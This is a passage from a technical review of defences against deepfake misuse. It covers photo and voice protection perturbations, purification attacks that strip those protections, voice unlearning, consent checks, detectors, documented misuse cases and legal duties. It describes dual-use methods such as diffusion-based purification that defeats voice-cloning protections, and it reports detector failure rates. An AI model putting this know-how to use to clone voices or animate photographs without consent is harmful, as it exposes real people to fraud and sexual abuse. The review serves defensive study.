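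Vid-Freeze, Anti-I2V, Anti-Prompt and PhaseBreak report results only for open models. Chowdhury and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are of limited use against closed services because they require the model's weights. Researchers can't make a perturbation on a closed model, but they could upload protected photographs to one and examine the resulting videos. Making two four-second clips of each of the 355 photographs used by Song and colleagues, one with protection and one without, would cost $852 at the earlier price of $0.30 a second. Until someone publishes such a test, owners have little reason to expect protection against services such as Seedance or Kling.

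### A published photograph cannot be updated

An owner has to choose the perturbation before publishing, while someone who saves the photograph can wait for a better generator. Software companies can patch a weakness after release, but the owner can't change copies that people have already downloaded. A platform could replace only the version it displays.

The person animating the photograph can also try several generators and keep the best result. If protection works against each of five generators 70% of the time, independently, it works against all five only 17% of the time. They may also find an unprotected photograph of the same face, perhaps posted by a friend.

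Newer work suggests that this is already a practical problem. *LETHE* (Li, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) states that existing methods struggle to protect strongly against modern generators under the usual limits on pixel changes. It proposes making the photograph's value vectors, which carry its content into later frames through attention, more alike. *I2V-DETACH* (October 2026) takes another approach. If either works better, a photograph protected with Anti-Prompt in July won't benefit.

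Song and colleagues hope for a universal perturbation that works on any photograph without being optimised for each one. This would save computing time, but the perturbation could still not be changed once a photograph was published. They also point out that protection can interfere with authorised uses, so owners should keep an unprotected original.

### When it is worth using

| Situation | Advice |
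| --- | --- |
| A new photograph, and a casual user with an open model | Worth trying if the computing is affordable. Make the protection on a large, recent model and test it on others. |
| A photograph that is already public | Little value, because unprotected copies may exist. Removing the photograph and reporting misuse are better uses of time. |
| A person with many unprotected photographs online | Little value for one more photograph. |
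| Misuse through a closed service | Don't rely on it. Checks by the service on uploaded faces cover old photographs as well as new ones. |
| A determined harasser | Don't rely on it. Limiting who can see the photograph gives better protection. |
| A platform that hosts photographs | Worth a trial for users at high risk. Apply the protection after resizing and compression, and test the files that visitors actually download. |

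A platform would find it hard to protect every upload. If each photograph takes seven minutes, one A100 can process about 205 a day, so a million daily uploads would require almost 4,900 A100s. Protecting photographs only on request would take far less computing, but the platform should tell users which generators it has tested the protection against and when, because people who believe a photograph is safe may share it more widely.

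## Protecting voices from being cloned

To protect a voice from being cloned, a speaker can alter a recording before publishing it, a developer can change the model so that it no longer copies that voice, and a service can check the recordings its users upload. Altering a recording has the same weakness as protecting a photograph, because the speaker can't update copies that others have already saved.

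### Measuring how alike two voices are

A speaker verification system, or verifier, turns each recording into a vector called a speaker embedding. It accepts two recordings as the same person if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. Some banks use verifiers to identify callers, and researchers use them to score clones. The usual measure of a verifier is its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person.

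*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 pairs of real recordings by the same speaker and 100 pairs by different speakers. Same-speaker pairs had an average similarity of 0.66, with the middle half of scores between 0.57 and 0.76. Different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17. These numbers apply only to the speaker verifier used in that paper. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used two other verifiers, with thresholds of 0.25 and about 0.70, so a score of 0.5 would count as the same speaker on the first but not on the second.

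A few seconds of speech are enough for zero-shot cloning because the model has already learned how people speak and how their voices differ. The reference recording only has to show where a new voice lies within the range of voices in the training data. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Voicebox on 50,000 hours of speech by about 7,000 people. Its clones from three-second recordings had an average similarity of 0.649 to the speaker, about the same as the similarity between two real recordings of one person.

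Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open cloning models in *RVCBench* and found that the cloned voice's similarity to the speaker rose quickly as the reference recording lengthened to about 8 to 12 seconds, then mostly levelled off. Publishing shorter clips therefore gives a speaker little protection.

### Shifting the voice without a change people can hear

Protective perturbations for speech are optimised much like those for photographs, but they usually target the speaker embedding. AntiFake (2023) alters a recording so that its embedding moves towards that of a different person. A cloning system that relies on the embedding then copies the wrong voice. AntiFake optimises the change against four speaker encoders at once, which makes it more likely to work against a system the user didn't anticipate.

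Many methods use masking to keep the change quiet. A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time, so software can estimate how much it can change each part of the spectrogram before a listener notices. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) trims any change that exceeds this estimate, with a small extra margin where the speech is already audible. AntiFake instead adds a penalty for poor sound quality to its objective, so the result is sensitive to the size of the penalty.

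Xu measured this trade-off on FreeVC, a voice conversion system, which changes the speaker of an existing recording instead of reading text. With a heavy quality penalty, AntiFake's recordings had a predicted quality of 3.80 out of 5, but a verifier rejected only 3% of the clones made from them. With a light penalty, the verifier rejected 95%, but quality fell to 1.57. With Silence-the-Mimic, the verifier rejected 98.8% of the clones, and the recordings had a predicted quality of 3.80. Silence-the-Mimic took 1 to 4 seconds per recording, compared with 38 to 58 for AntiFake at its official setting. None of the three voice converters in this study is a diffusion model, and the fourth system, GPT-SoVITS, has an autoregressive first stage, so the results are only weak evidence about diffusion models.

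Shifting the embedding works less well against systems that also use the recording itself. Fan and colleagues couldn't get two older protections, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, to work against SeedVC, a diffusion system that uses spectral features as well as an embedding.

Two methods attack the generator more directly. *SafeSpeech* (2025) optimises the perturbation against a stand-in speech model, and protects against both fine-tuning on someone's recordings and zero-shot cloning. Making a perturbation for one speaker takes about 10.6 seconds, and that perturbation can then protect continuous speech. *VoiceCloak* (2025) targets diffusion-based cloning. It disrupts the attention that carries information from the reference recording and diverts the denoising process. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC disrupted most of the 18 models more than rival protections did.

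### How much protection De-AntiFake removed

Fan and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker cleans the recording before cloning the voice. Their attacker can't record the victim directly and doesn't know which protection the victim used, but can collect published recordings and may notice faint noise or a failed clone. The protector usually knows which cloning system the attacker will use, an advantage protectors would rarely have in practice.

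Diffusion-based purification adds a little noise to the recording to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a model trained on clean speech. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, and too much erases details of the voice. Earlier purifiers were built to help speech classifiers, which don't need those details. Fan and colleagues added a second diffusion model that restores them, guided by the sequence of speech sounds. That sequence remains reliable because the protections target the speaker's identity and leave the words mostly intact.

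The tests covered AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, using 25 speakers and six cloning systems. DiffVC and SeedVC generate by denoising, TorToise combines an autoregressive stage with a diffusion stage, and YourTTS, SV2TTS and OpenVoice V2 use neither diffusion nor flow matching. The table gives the share of clones that the two verifiers accepted as the real speaker.

| Protection | Protected recording | After the best earlier purifier | After the De-AntiFake purifier |
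| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% / 11% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% / 4% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |

AntiFake kept the most protection after purification, but the two verifiers still rejected only 34% and 24% of the clones made from speech it had protected. These figures may overstate the remaining protection. The test included every clone that had passed at least one verifier without protection, so the other verifier would have rejected some of them anyway.

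Purification raised the verifiers' acceptance rates for DiffVC clones of AntiFake-protected speech from 3% and 4% to 67% and 82%. AntiFake was weaker against SeedVC even before purification, because SeedVC's encoder wasn't among the four that AntiFake targets. The verifiers accepted 33% and 46% of SeedVC's clones before purification, and 70% and 81% afterwards. An owner who guesses the wrong cloning system can therefore lose much of the protection even if the attacker doesn't purify the audio.

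Fan and colleagues also tried to design a protection to withstand the purifier, using AttackVC and DiffVC. One verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones, but the researchers had to approximate how the purifier responds to small changes, so a better optimiser might produce a stronger protection. In a listening test with 20 people, purification also made the clones sound more like the original speaker.

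### Whether newer defences have an answer

*TTS-Guard* (2026) reports the same weakness, with AntiFake's protection rate falling from 97% to 41% after De-AntiFake's purifier was applied. TTS-Guard's own method held up better, but it is designed to help developers prove that someone has copied their speech model, not to prevent voice cloning.

Xu tested Silence-the-Mimic after four simple kinds of processing, including filtering and resampling, and a verifier still rejected at least 91% of the clones. This doesn't show that Silence-the-Mimic would withstand De-AntiFake, because simple processing had hardly weakened AntiFake either. Jin and colleagues found that SPEC mostly survived an ordinary speech denoiser, but that doesn't show it would withstand De-AntiFake either.

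Verifiers rejected 71.5% of the clones that the commercial service ElevenLabs made from recordings protected with Silence-the-Mimic. They rejected 81.8% with AntiFake, but its protected recordings sounded much worse. Xu gives no matching figure for unprotected recordings, so some of these clones may have failed for other reasons. The results still suggest that perturbations can affect a closed service when nobody purifies the recordings first.

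Another approach is to make the change audible. *SceneGuard* (2025) adds background noise that suits the setting of the recording, on the theory that such noise is harder to separate from the speech. That could suit a video filmed in a café, but not an audiobook. *MUTE* (2026) protects real recordings from being used to animate the lips of a portrait, but not from voice cloning. It disrupted lip movement more than rival methods did, even after purification and on video models it wasn't made for.

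None of these results shows a recording protection from 2026 withstanding the De-AntiFake purifier. A perturbation may still stop someone from cloning a voice if they upload a saved clip without cleaning it, but that isn't a good reason for speakers to publish more freely.

### Teaching a model to forget a voice

A developer can change the model instead, which also protects people whose recordings are already public. Deleting a person's recordings from the training data doesn't help much. When Kim and colleagues retrained Voicebox from scratch without ten speakers, the similarity of its clones to those speakers fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. The model could still clone their voices from a short recording, as it can for any speaker it wasn't trained on.

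Their method, teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), trains the model to ignore certain voices. Given text $y$ without a reference recording, the original model $\theta$ speaks in a voice that depends on the random starting noise. TGU uses this speech as the training target whenever the new model $\theta^-$ receives a recording $x^f$ of a speaker it should forget:

$$\theta^-(x^f, y) \approx \theta(y)$$

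Ordinary training on other speakers continues during unlearning so that the model can still copy their voices. A simpler version, sample-guided unlearning (SGU), uses real recordings of other people as targets, but the recordings' timing doesn't match the text and the results are worse.

Kim and colleagues wanted the replacement voice to vary, because someone could undo a fixed change, such as a constant shift in pitch. Their measure of this, spk-ZRF, compares two speaker embeddings for each test item:

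$$\text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{JSD}\big(\operatorname{softmax}(s_i),\, \operatorname{softmax}(r_i)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the embedding of the new model's speech, $r_i$ is the embedding of speech that the original model generated from the text alone, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A higher score is supposed to mean a more random voice.

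The measure is weak evidence of randomness. TGU scored 0.871 on the forgotten speakers, but the original model, which copied them faithfully, scored 0.846. The formula also doesn't compare the new model's outputs with each other. A model that always produced the same average-sounding voice would be fairly close to every random voice, so it could score higher than a model whose voice varied.

The similarity results are more convincing. For the ten forgotten speakers, similarity fell to 0.169, within the normal range for different people. Listeners rated the likeness 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44. For voices that resembled a forgotten speaker's, average similarity fell only slightly, from 0.637 to 0.622. The main drawback is that unlearning ten speakers took 145,000 training steps, 29% as many as the original training.

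### Steering the voice during generation

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, avoid retraining. Their method, TruS, works on F5-TTS and needs one recording of the person who has opted out. It compares the model's internal activations $X$ for that person with the average $P$ for 30 other speakers. The difference gives a direction $S$ associated with the person's identity, and TruS removes the part of the activations that lies along it:

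$$S = \frac{X-P}{\lVert X-P\rVert_2}, \qquad \bar X = X - \alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1.2. TruS makes this correction only in the layers and at the generation steps where the person differs most from the average, which limits the damage to the words.

Both base models in the table use flow matching. Each arrow points from the original model to the altered one. The word error rate is the share of words that a transcription system got wrong.

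| Method and model | Speaker to block | Similarity to that speaker | Word errors for that speaker | Similarity for other speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TGU on Voicebox | In training data | 0.708 → 0.169 | 2.1% → 2.4% | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| TGU on Voicebox | Not in training data | 0.678 → 0.186 | 5.1% → 5.3% | 0.649 → 0.630 |
| TGU on F5-TTS | In training data | 0.657 → 0.510 | 3.4% → 4.0% | 0.678 → 0.549 |
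| SGU on F5-TTS | In training data | 0.657 → 0.106 | 3.4% → 3.7% | 0.678 → 0.290 |
| TruS on F5-TTS | In training data | 0.657 → 0.477 | 3.4% → 3.3% | Unchanged |
| TruS on F5-TTS | Not in training data | 0.668 → 0.488 | 2.0% → 3.3% | Unchanged |

Lee and colleagues write that the earlier methods can't handle speakers absent from the training data, but the second row contradicts this. Even after 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, their version of TGU forgot far less than the original did on Voicebox. The different base model may explain this, or the new implementation may have needed more tuning. Until someone repeats the experiment, developers shouldn't assume that TGU's results on Voicebox carry over to F5-TTS.

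TruS works equally well for people inside and outside the training data, but it doesn't remove enough of the voice. Its similarity score of 0.48 is much closer to the typical score for the same speaker than to the score for different speakers, assuming the verifiers in the two papers score voices similarly.

The "unchanged" entries also depend on the service recognising people who have opted out, because TruS acts only when the reference recording belongs to one of them. Refusing the request is then simpler and protects the person completely. TruS would make more sense for a service that wants to return usable speech in another voice.

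Neither method restricts someone who has an unmodified copy of the weights. A user can run F5-TTS without TruS, and copies of a model downloaded before TGU changed it can still clone the voices it was meant to remove. Unlearning offers more protection when the developer keeps the weights private.

### What a service can check before cloning

The spoken consent check described earlier works best when the service picks a random sentence for the user to record. Software can then check the words as well as the voice, and an old recording of the victim won't contain that sentence.

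An attacker can use an open model to generate a clone that says the sentence, though. In tests by Fan and colleagues, 739 of 750 clones made from unprotected recordings passed at least one of two verifiers. Both verifiers were good at telling real people apart, with equal error rates of 1.8% and 1.6%, but this doesn't help much against a good imitation. After AntiFake's recordings were purified, clones from diffusion systems and other systems passed at broadly similar rates. The first verifier accepted 67% to 70% of clones from the two diffusion systems and 63% to 67% from the other four. The second accepted 81% to 82% and 69% to 78%, respectively.

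The spoken check therefore also needs a detector for synthetic speech. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on clones from each of their 18 models. The table gives the median equal error rate for some of them, and random guessing would give 50%.

| Cloning model | Type | Median equal error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OZSpeech | Flow matching | 0.7% |
| F5-TTS | Flow matching | 12.3% |
| ZipVoice | Flow matching | 13.0% |
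| XTTS-v2 | Autoregressive | 5.0% |
| Spark-TTS | Autoregressive | 36.3% |
| GLM-TTS | Hybrid | 31.7% |
| CosyVoice 2 | Hybrid | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-TTS | Hybrid | 41.3% |

At a 12.3% error rate, a detector would miss about one F5-TTS clone in eight and reject about one honest user in eight. A service can choose a detector that is better than the median, but an attacker can also choose a model whose clones are harder to detect. Clones from pure flow-matching models were easier to detect than those from hybrids in this test, but the models also differ in age and training data, so model type may not be the reason.

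With a blocked-voice list, the service instead stores embeddings of people who don't want to be cloned and compares every uploaded recording with them. This needs no action from the user, but it protects only people on the list, who have to trust the service with their voiceprints. False matches also become more likely as the list grows. With an error rate of 1.6% per comparison and independent errors, almost every honest user would match somebody on a list of 1,000 people. Keeping wrongful blocks below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per comparison, and a threshold that strict would miss more recordings of the people on the list.

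Protective perturbations can also make blocked-voice lists less effective. AntiFake is designed to make a recording's embedding resemble another person's, so a service may fail to match a protected recording to the speaker's entry on its list. If the perturbation affects the cloning model less than it affects the model that checks the list, the protection makes the voice easier to clone through that service.

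A service can also use account controls, which work without recognising a voice. It can verify customers' identities, limit how many different voices an account may clone, and keep logs that connect a watermarked recording to the account that made it. These controls rarely prevent a first clone, but they make it harder to continue cloning after a complaint. Stolen accounts weaken them, and identity checks put off some legitimate users.

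A spoken check is the best default because it protects even people who have never heard of the service. A list of protected voices is a useful addition for public figures and previous victims if a person reviews disputed matches.

### Choosing a defence

| Who | Situation | What to do | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker | New recording | Limit who can download it. Add a perturbation if the sound quality is acceptable. | Cloning after purification, or from another recording |
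| Speaker | Recordings already public | Ask cloning services to block the voice, and turn off voice login at banks. | Cloning with an open model |
| Model publisher | Weights stay private | Check recordings at the point of access. Use unlearning for a small number of lasting requests, and test it on similar voices. | Voices that nobody has asked to block |
| Model publisher | Weights will be public | Do any unlearning before release, and consider withholding the part that copies voices. | Fine-tuning, and use of other open models |
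| Service | Clones voices for customers | Require a random spoken sentence, with a clone detector. Add a blocked-voice list and account limits. | Clones that pass the detector, and stolen accounts |
| Service | Identifies callers by voice | Require a second proof of identity that doesn't depend on the voice. | Theft of the second proof |

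## Preparing for documented misuse

Consent checks, filters and watermarks all let some misuse through, so operators have to decide in advance how to respond to it. Published cases usually describe the victim and the clip in detail but rarely identify the generator. In most of the cases below, nobody has established that the tool was a diffusion model.

### Sexual imagery without consent and child abuse material

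The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed about 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law. The 2025 total counts only videos that IWF analysts found and judged criminal, so it depends on where they looked and can't be used to estimate how many exist.

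The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025. Most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while screening data for AI training, so the large total does not measure how much abuse material was generated with AI.

In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making thousands of abuse images using Stable Diffusion, an image diffusion model with open weights. Europol announced 25 arrests in February 2025 in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated abuse images, but it didn't name the generator. Filters on a hosted service don't affect people who run an open model themselves, but sites that share adapters can remove those made to produce abuse images.

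Official figures for adults are scarcer. South Korean police recorded about 1,200 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2024, and around 80% of the suspects they caught were teenagers. The total includes only cases that reached the police, and many victims never find out about the deepfakes or never report them.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a well-documented recent case of misuse. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked it to put real women into revealing clothes or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The group included images of people in swimwear and didn't check how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent, so three million is not a count of victims. xAI has described Aurora, an image model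 it introduced for Grok in 2024, as autoregressive, so this case may not involve a diffusion model. Grok also posted its pictures as public replies. An operator whose system publishes pictures as it generates them has no second chance to check them before others see them.

### Fraud with a cloned voice or face

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 22,000 AI-related complaints in 2025, with reported losses of about $893 million. These figures include scams that used machine-written messages and fake profiles, so they overstate fraud by cloned voice or face. But they leave out victims who never realised a voice was fake.

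In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore joined a video call with people who appeared to be the company's chief executive and other colleagues, and then transferred more than $499,000. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong secured the money within days because the company reported the fraud quickly. A few months later, the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers.

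The public accounts of both cases leave the generator unidentified, so it would be a mistake to assume diffusion.

### False news footage

There appears to be no official count of false news videos, partly because agencies would have to agree on what is news and what is satire, but individual cases are easy to find. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake bulletin in the style of the public broadcaster RTÉ showed Catherine Connolly, the candidate who went on to win, withdrawing from the race.

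A year later, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* on TikTok videos found by Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection. Users had altered real arrest footage, apparently from reality television, to show police officers kissing and groping the people they were arresting. Most of the people arrested were women, often in handcuffs, and some appeared to smile. The users put each fake scene before a longer video of the arrest, probably to keep people watching. The report does not name a generator.

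Several of the safeguards described so far work poorly on these videos. A detector that averages its score over the whole video may miss a few altered seconds. Some of the videos already disclosed the use of AI and carried an entertainment disclaimer, which didn't help the people shown. Comparing a suspect video with the original broadcast would probably work better than looking for traces of a generator, since the original shows exactly what changed. TikTok removed the examples the journalist had flagged, but it is unclear how many similar videos remained.

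### Seedance 2.0 and the copied performers

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026, and clips it generated of film stars and characters spread within days. The best-known clip, posted by the director Ruairí Robinson, shows Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise and accusing him of killing Jeffrey Epstein. Asia Financial describes others, including one of Kanye West and Kim Kardashian singing in Mandarin. Some clips drew millions of views, according to SpaceDaily's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). Seedance 2.0 is probably a diffusion model, but ByteDance hasn't confirmed its architecture.

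The studios complained mainly about copyright. Their trade group, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), accused the service of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day (Thubron, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 AI video generator sparks Hollywood outcry after viral clip*). Disney and Paramount sent cease-and-desist letters. The MPA followed on 20 February with its own, which included examples of copied characters (Axios, *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*, 2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' voices and likenesses (Fortune, 2026).

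An operator needs different measures for each complaint. Blocking real faces would not stop videos of cartoon characters such as SpongeBob. That takes a filter for famous characters, which would miss an actor who is not playing one. Sony also asked ByteDance to remove Sony's works from its training data, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk (2026), and an output filter cannot do that.

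### How Robinson made the clip

Robinson wrote that the fight came from a two-line prompt. Kotaku reports that Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, doubted this because the camera movement looked too good. He found that Seedance's website had green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. He suspects that someone filmed the stuntmen from several angles, generated a clip for each angle with the actors' faces as references, and joined the clips.

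The matching choreography is good evidence that the footage and the clip are connected, and Seedance 2.0 accepts reference clips and pictures. But the match doesn't prove which files the request included. ByteDance could presumably find out from its logs.

Which safeguard would have worked depends on whether the request included photographs of Cruise and Pitt. If it did, a check on uploaded faces could have stopped the clip. If two lines of text were enough, the model had learned the actors' faces in training, and only a check on the prompt or the finished video would have helped. An operator that receives such a complaint should look up the full request before deciding what to fix. This matters little to the actors, since the clip used their faces without permission either way.

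### What ByteDance changed

ByteDance first promised stronger safeguards without giving details. In March it reportedly shelved the global launch while its lawyers and engineers worked on the problem. Paying users in China complained that the new filters rejected harmless prompts much more often, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. These complaints don't establish a rate, but they point to a common mistake after a scandal, which is to tighten a filter without measuring how much legitimate work it blocks.

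At the end of March, ByteDance began a limited release of Seedance 2.0 through CapCut in seven countries, excluding the United States and India. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists the safeguards, which included visible and invisible marks, C2PA metadata, monitoring for copyright violations, and the blocks on real faces and protected characters. An outside red team helped prepare them. The article also mentions tests in which creative prompts still produced inexact likenesses of real people or protected characters, but it gives no success rate.

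On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance signed an agreement covering Seedance and the image generator Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). The MPA declined to describe the specific guardrails, the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood strikes first AI copyright truce with ByteDance* (2026) reports, so outsiders can't check whether ByteDance is keeping to them. TV Technology's *MPA, ByteDance Reach AI Copyright Protection Deal* calls the document a memorandum of understanding and names the services that offer the models, including TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina. It isn't clear whether resellers such as Higgsfield have to apply the same safeguards. The MPA represents studios, so the deal does little for a private person whose face appears in a clip.

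### Whether Seedance 2.5 improved

ByteDance and the MPA, the parties to the agreement, both say that version 2.5 protects intellectual property better. Both have an interest in saying so, in the MPA's case because it would show that its pressure worked.

There is a little outside evidence. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a brief of a Deadline exclusive, reports research in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to copy Hollywood material. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports the same finding, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. Neither summary gives the number of attempts, the route tested or how often the service refused permitted requests.

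Version 2.5 probably does block obvious requests better, because ByteDance had months to improve the blocking and strong reasons to do so. How well it handles disguised requests is unknown. A convincing test would send the same requests to both versions through the same route, including some that misspell a character's name or only describe the character. The large multimodal test described earlier covered only version 2.0 and had no category for copyright or likeness, so it doesn't fill this gap.

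### How well people recognise generated media

People don't spot fakes reliably, which limits how much an operator can leave to its viewers. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, covering 56 papers and about 86,000 participants, found an average accuracy of 57% for video and 62% for audio, where guessing would give 50%. Both confidence intervals included 50%. Most of the studies used older face swaps and synthetic voices, so the averages don't describe current diffusion models.

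In a study by Mai and colleagues (2023), 529 listeners correctly identified generated speech in English and Mandarin 73% of the time. The speech came from VITS, an older system that isn't a diffusion model. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested voice clones from ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose design isn't public. Listeners recognised a voice as generated about 60% of the time. They judged a clone and a real recording to be from the same person about 80% of the time, which is more worrying for fraud.

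Runway tested its recent Gen-4.5 model on about 1,000 people, who each judged whether 20 five-second clips were real or generated. They were right 57% of the time, and fewer than one in ten did significantly better than guessing. Runway benefits from a low score, so an independent repeat would be useful. Longer clips would also give viewers more chances to notice an error.

Creative Bloq's *AI video is entering a truly troubling era* cites a study of more than 2,000 people in which only 0.1% could consistently tell real pictures and videos from fake ones. This figure and the 57% measure different things. If "consistently" means getting every item right, someone with 70% accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. The article also cites a London School of Economics experiment in which accuracy on fake videos was around 60%, in line with the other results.

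In practice, people also have context. Knowing that a candidate is still campaigning is a better clue than anything in the pixels. But people scrolling through a feed aren't looking for fakes the way participants in these experiments were, so they may well be worse at spotting them.

### Detectors on generators they have not seen

Detection of unmarked fakes relies on traces left by the generator, and a new generator may leave different ones. Vahdati and colleagues (2024) found that detectors trained on generated images did badly on generated video, and that video compression didn't explain the failure. Detectors trained on video worked well on generators included in their training data but less well on new ones. Training them on a small number of clips from the new generator restored most of the accuracy. A platform should therefore collect sample clips whenever a major model comes out and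 promptly retrain its detector.

Chandra and colleagues (2025) built Deepfake-Eval-2024 from 45 hours of video and 56 hours of audio that had circulated online. The AUC of open detectors fell by 50% for video and 48% for audio compared with older benchmarks, enough to bring a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better than open ones, but worse than the researchers' estimate for human forensic analysts. The collection mixes many kinds of manipulation, and the generator is unknown for most of it. The choice of generator can matter a great deal, as the results for speech detectors discussed earlier showed.

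A detector's score helps reviewers decide which videos to look at first, but it is weak evidence for accusing someone or declaring a news video real. Before relying on a video's score, a reviewer should look for the earliest copy, check the metadata and any watermark, and ask the people shown about it.

### Legal duties

| Law | When it applies | Who it covers | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
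| EU AI Act, labelling rules | From 2 August 2026; generators already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks | Providers of generators, and people who use them professionally | Providers mark output so that software can recognise it. Professional users disclose deepfakes. |
| EU AI Act, new ban | From 2 December 2026 | Providers and professional users | No systems intended to make sexual imagery of real people without consent or child abuse material, and none that lack reasonable safeguards against it |
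| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Criminal offences since 19 May 2025; removal duty since 19 May 2026 | Anyone who publishes intimate imagery without consent; platforms for user content | Platforms remove it within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. |
| China's labelling measures | Since 1 September 2025 | Generation services, sharing platforms, app stores and users | Services add a label that people can see or hear, and metadata that identifies the provider. |

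The EU ban changes the most for operators because it covers general-purpose generators as well as apps sold for undressing people. If a model readily produces such material, its operator can't rely on terms of use alone as a defence. The Act doesn't list which safeguards count as reasonable, so dated test results with success rates, like those described earlier, will probably be an operator's best evidence.

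The labelling duty for professional users is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work, where they need only disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The duty doesn't apply to someone who posts a deepfake for purely personal reasons, but it probably applies to a TikTok account that earns money from altered arrest videos.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers realistic AI-made pictures and videos, which it calls digital forgeries, but not audio on its own. A service with a public feed is likely to count as a platform under the Act, while a service that offers only a programming interface may not. The Act's definition requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so the clips of officers kissing and groping clothed people probably fall outside it. An operator whose removal policy copies that definition would leave those clips online.

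China's rules also require platforms to check uploaded files for the metadata and label a clip as generated if they find it. If a platform finds no metadata but detects other traces of generation, it must label the clip as suspected of being generated. A service can supply a clip without the visible label at a user's request, but it must then make the user responsible for labelling and keep a record for at least six months.

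### Responding to an incident

A reporting form should work without an account, because victims often don't have one. It should ask for a link instead of a copy of the clip, so victims don't have to send the material again. Staff then sort reports by harm, since a fraud in progress and a copied cartoon character need different people to handle them.

| Harm | First outside contact | Most urgent step |
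| --- | --- | --- |
| Child abuse material | NCMEC in the United States, or the national hotline or police elsewhere | Block access and restrict who on the staff can open the file |
| Sexual imagery of an adult | The victim, then other platforms with copies | Remove the clip and known copies |
| Fraud | The bank, then the police | Stop the payment |
| False news footage | The person or organisation shown | Limit the spread while someone checks the facts |
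| Copied performer or character | The rights holder or the performer's representative | Find the request and the route it came through |

The operator should preserve evidence before the normal deletion schedule removes it. It needs the full request, including any rewritten prompt and reference files, the finished clip, the model version, the filters' decisions and the account records. It should hash each file and log who opens it to help show later that nobody changed the evidence. US law requires providers to report child abuse material they find to NCMEC and to preserve the contents of the report for a year. Staff should never try to recreate such material to find out how the filter failed.

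Removing one link rarely removes every copy of a clip. A perceptual hash, unlike an ordinary one, stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the clip, so the operator can use it to search for copies. Adults can create hashes of intimate images on their own devices through StopNCII.org, and NCMEC runs a similar service for people who were under 18 in the picture. Participating platforms receive only the hashes, not the images.

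To trace a clip, the operator reads its watermark or searches the stored fingerprints of past output. Someone should then confirm that the logged clip resembles the suspect one before the operator suspends anyone or gives a name to the police. If the clip was generated through a reseller, the reseller may be the only one who knows who the customer is, so its contract should require it to keep records and answer the operator's questions quickly.

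The person in the clip is often not a customer, so the usual account notice won't reach them. The operator should tell them what it found and removed, how long it will keep the evidence, and how to report the matter to the police. The message shouldn't include the clip. The operator should also ask for a safe way to get in touch, because the person responsible may be a partner who can read the victim's email.

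Once the urgent work is done, engineers can reproduce the failure using fictional or consenting people and find which check missed it. They should add the case and several variations to the regular safety test, along with harmless requests that look similar. The fix then has to reach every app, interface and reseller that offers the model.

### Confirming a payment through another channel

Fraud requires one more precaution because the target often has only minutes to decide. A speech detector is little help because, at the error rates reported earlier, it would flag so many genuine calls that staff would soon ignore its warnings.

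With an out-of-band check, employees don't have to judge whether a voice or face is real. The employee ends the call and contacts the supposed caller on a number the company already had. A second person then approves the payment. The rule has to apply to every large transfer and every change of bank details, including requests from the chief executive, because fraudsters rely on employees' reluctance to question a superior. In the Singapore case, calling the real chief executive before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud.

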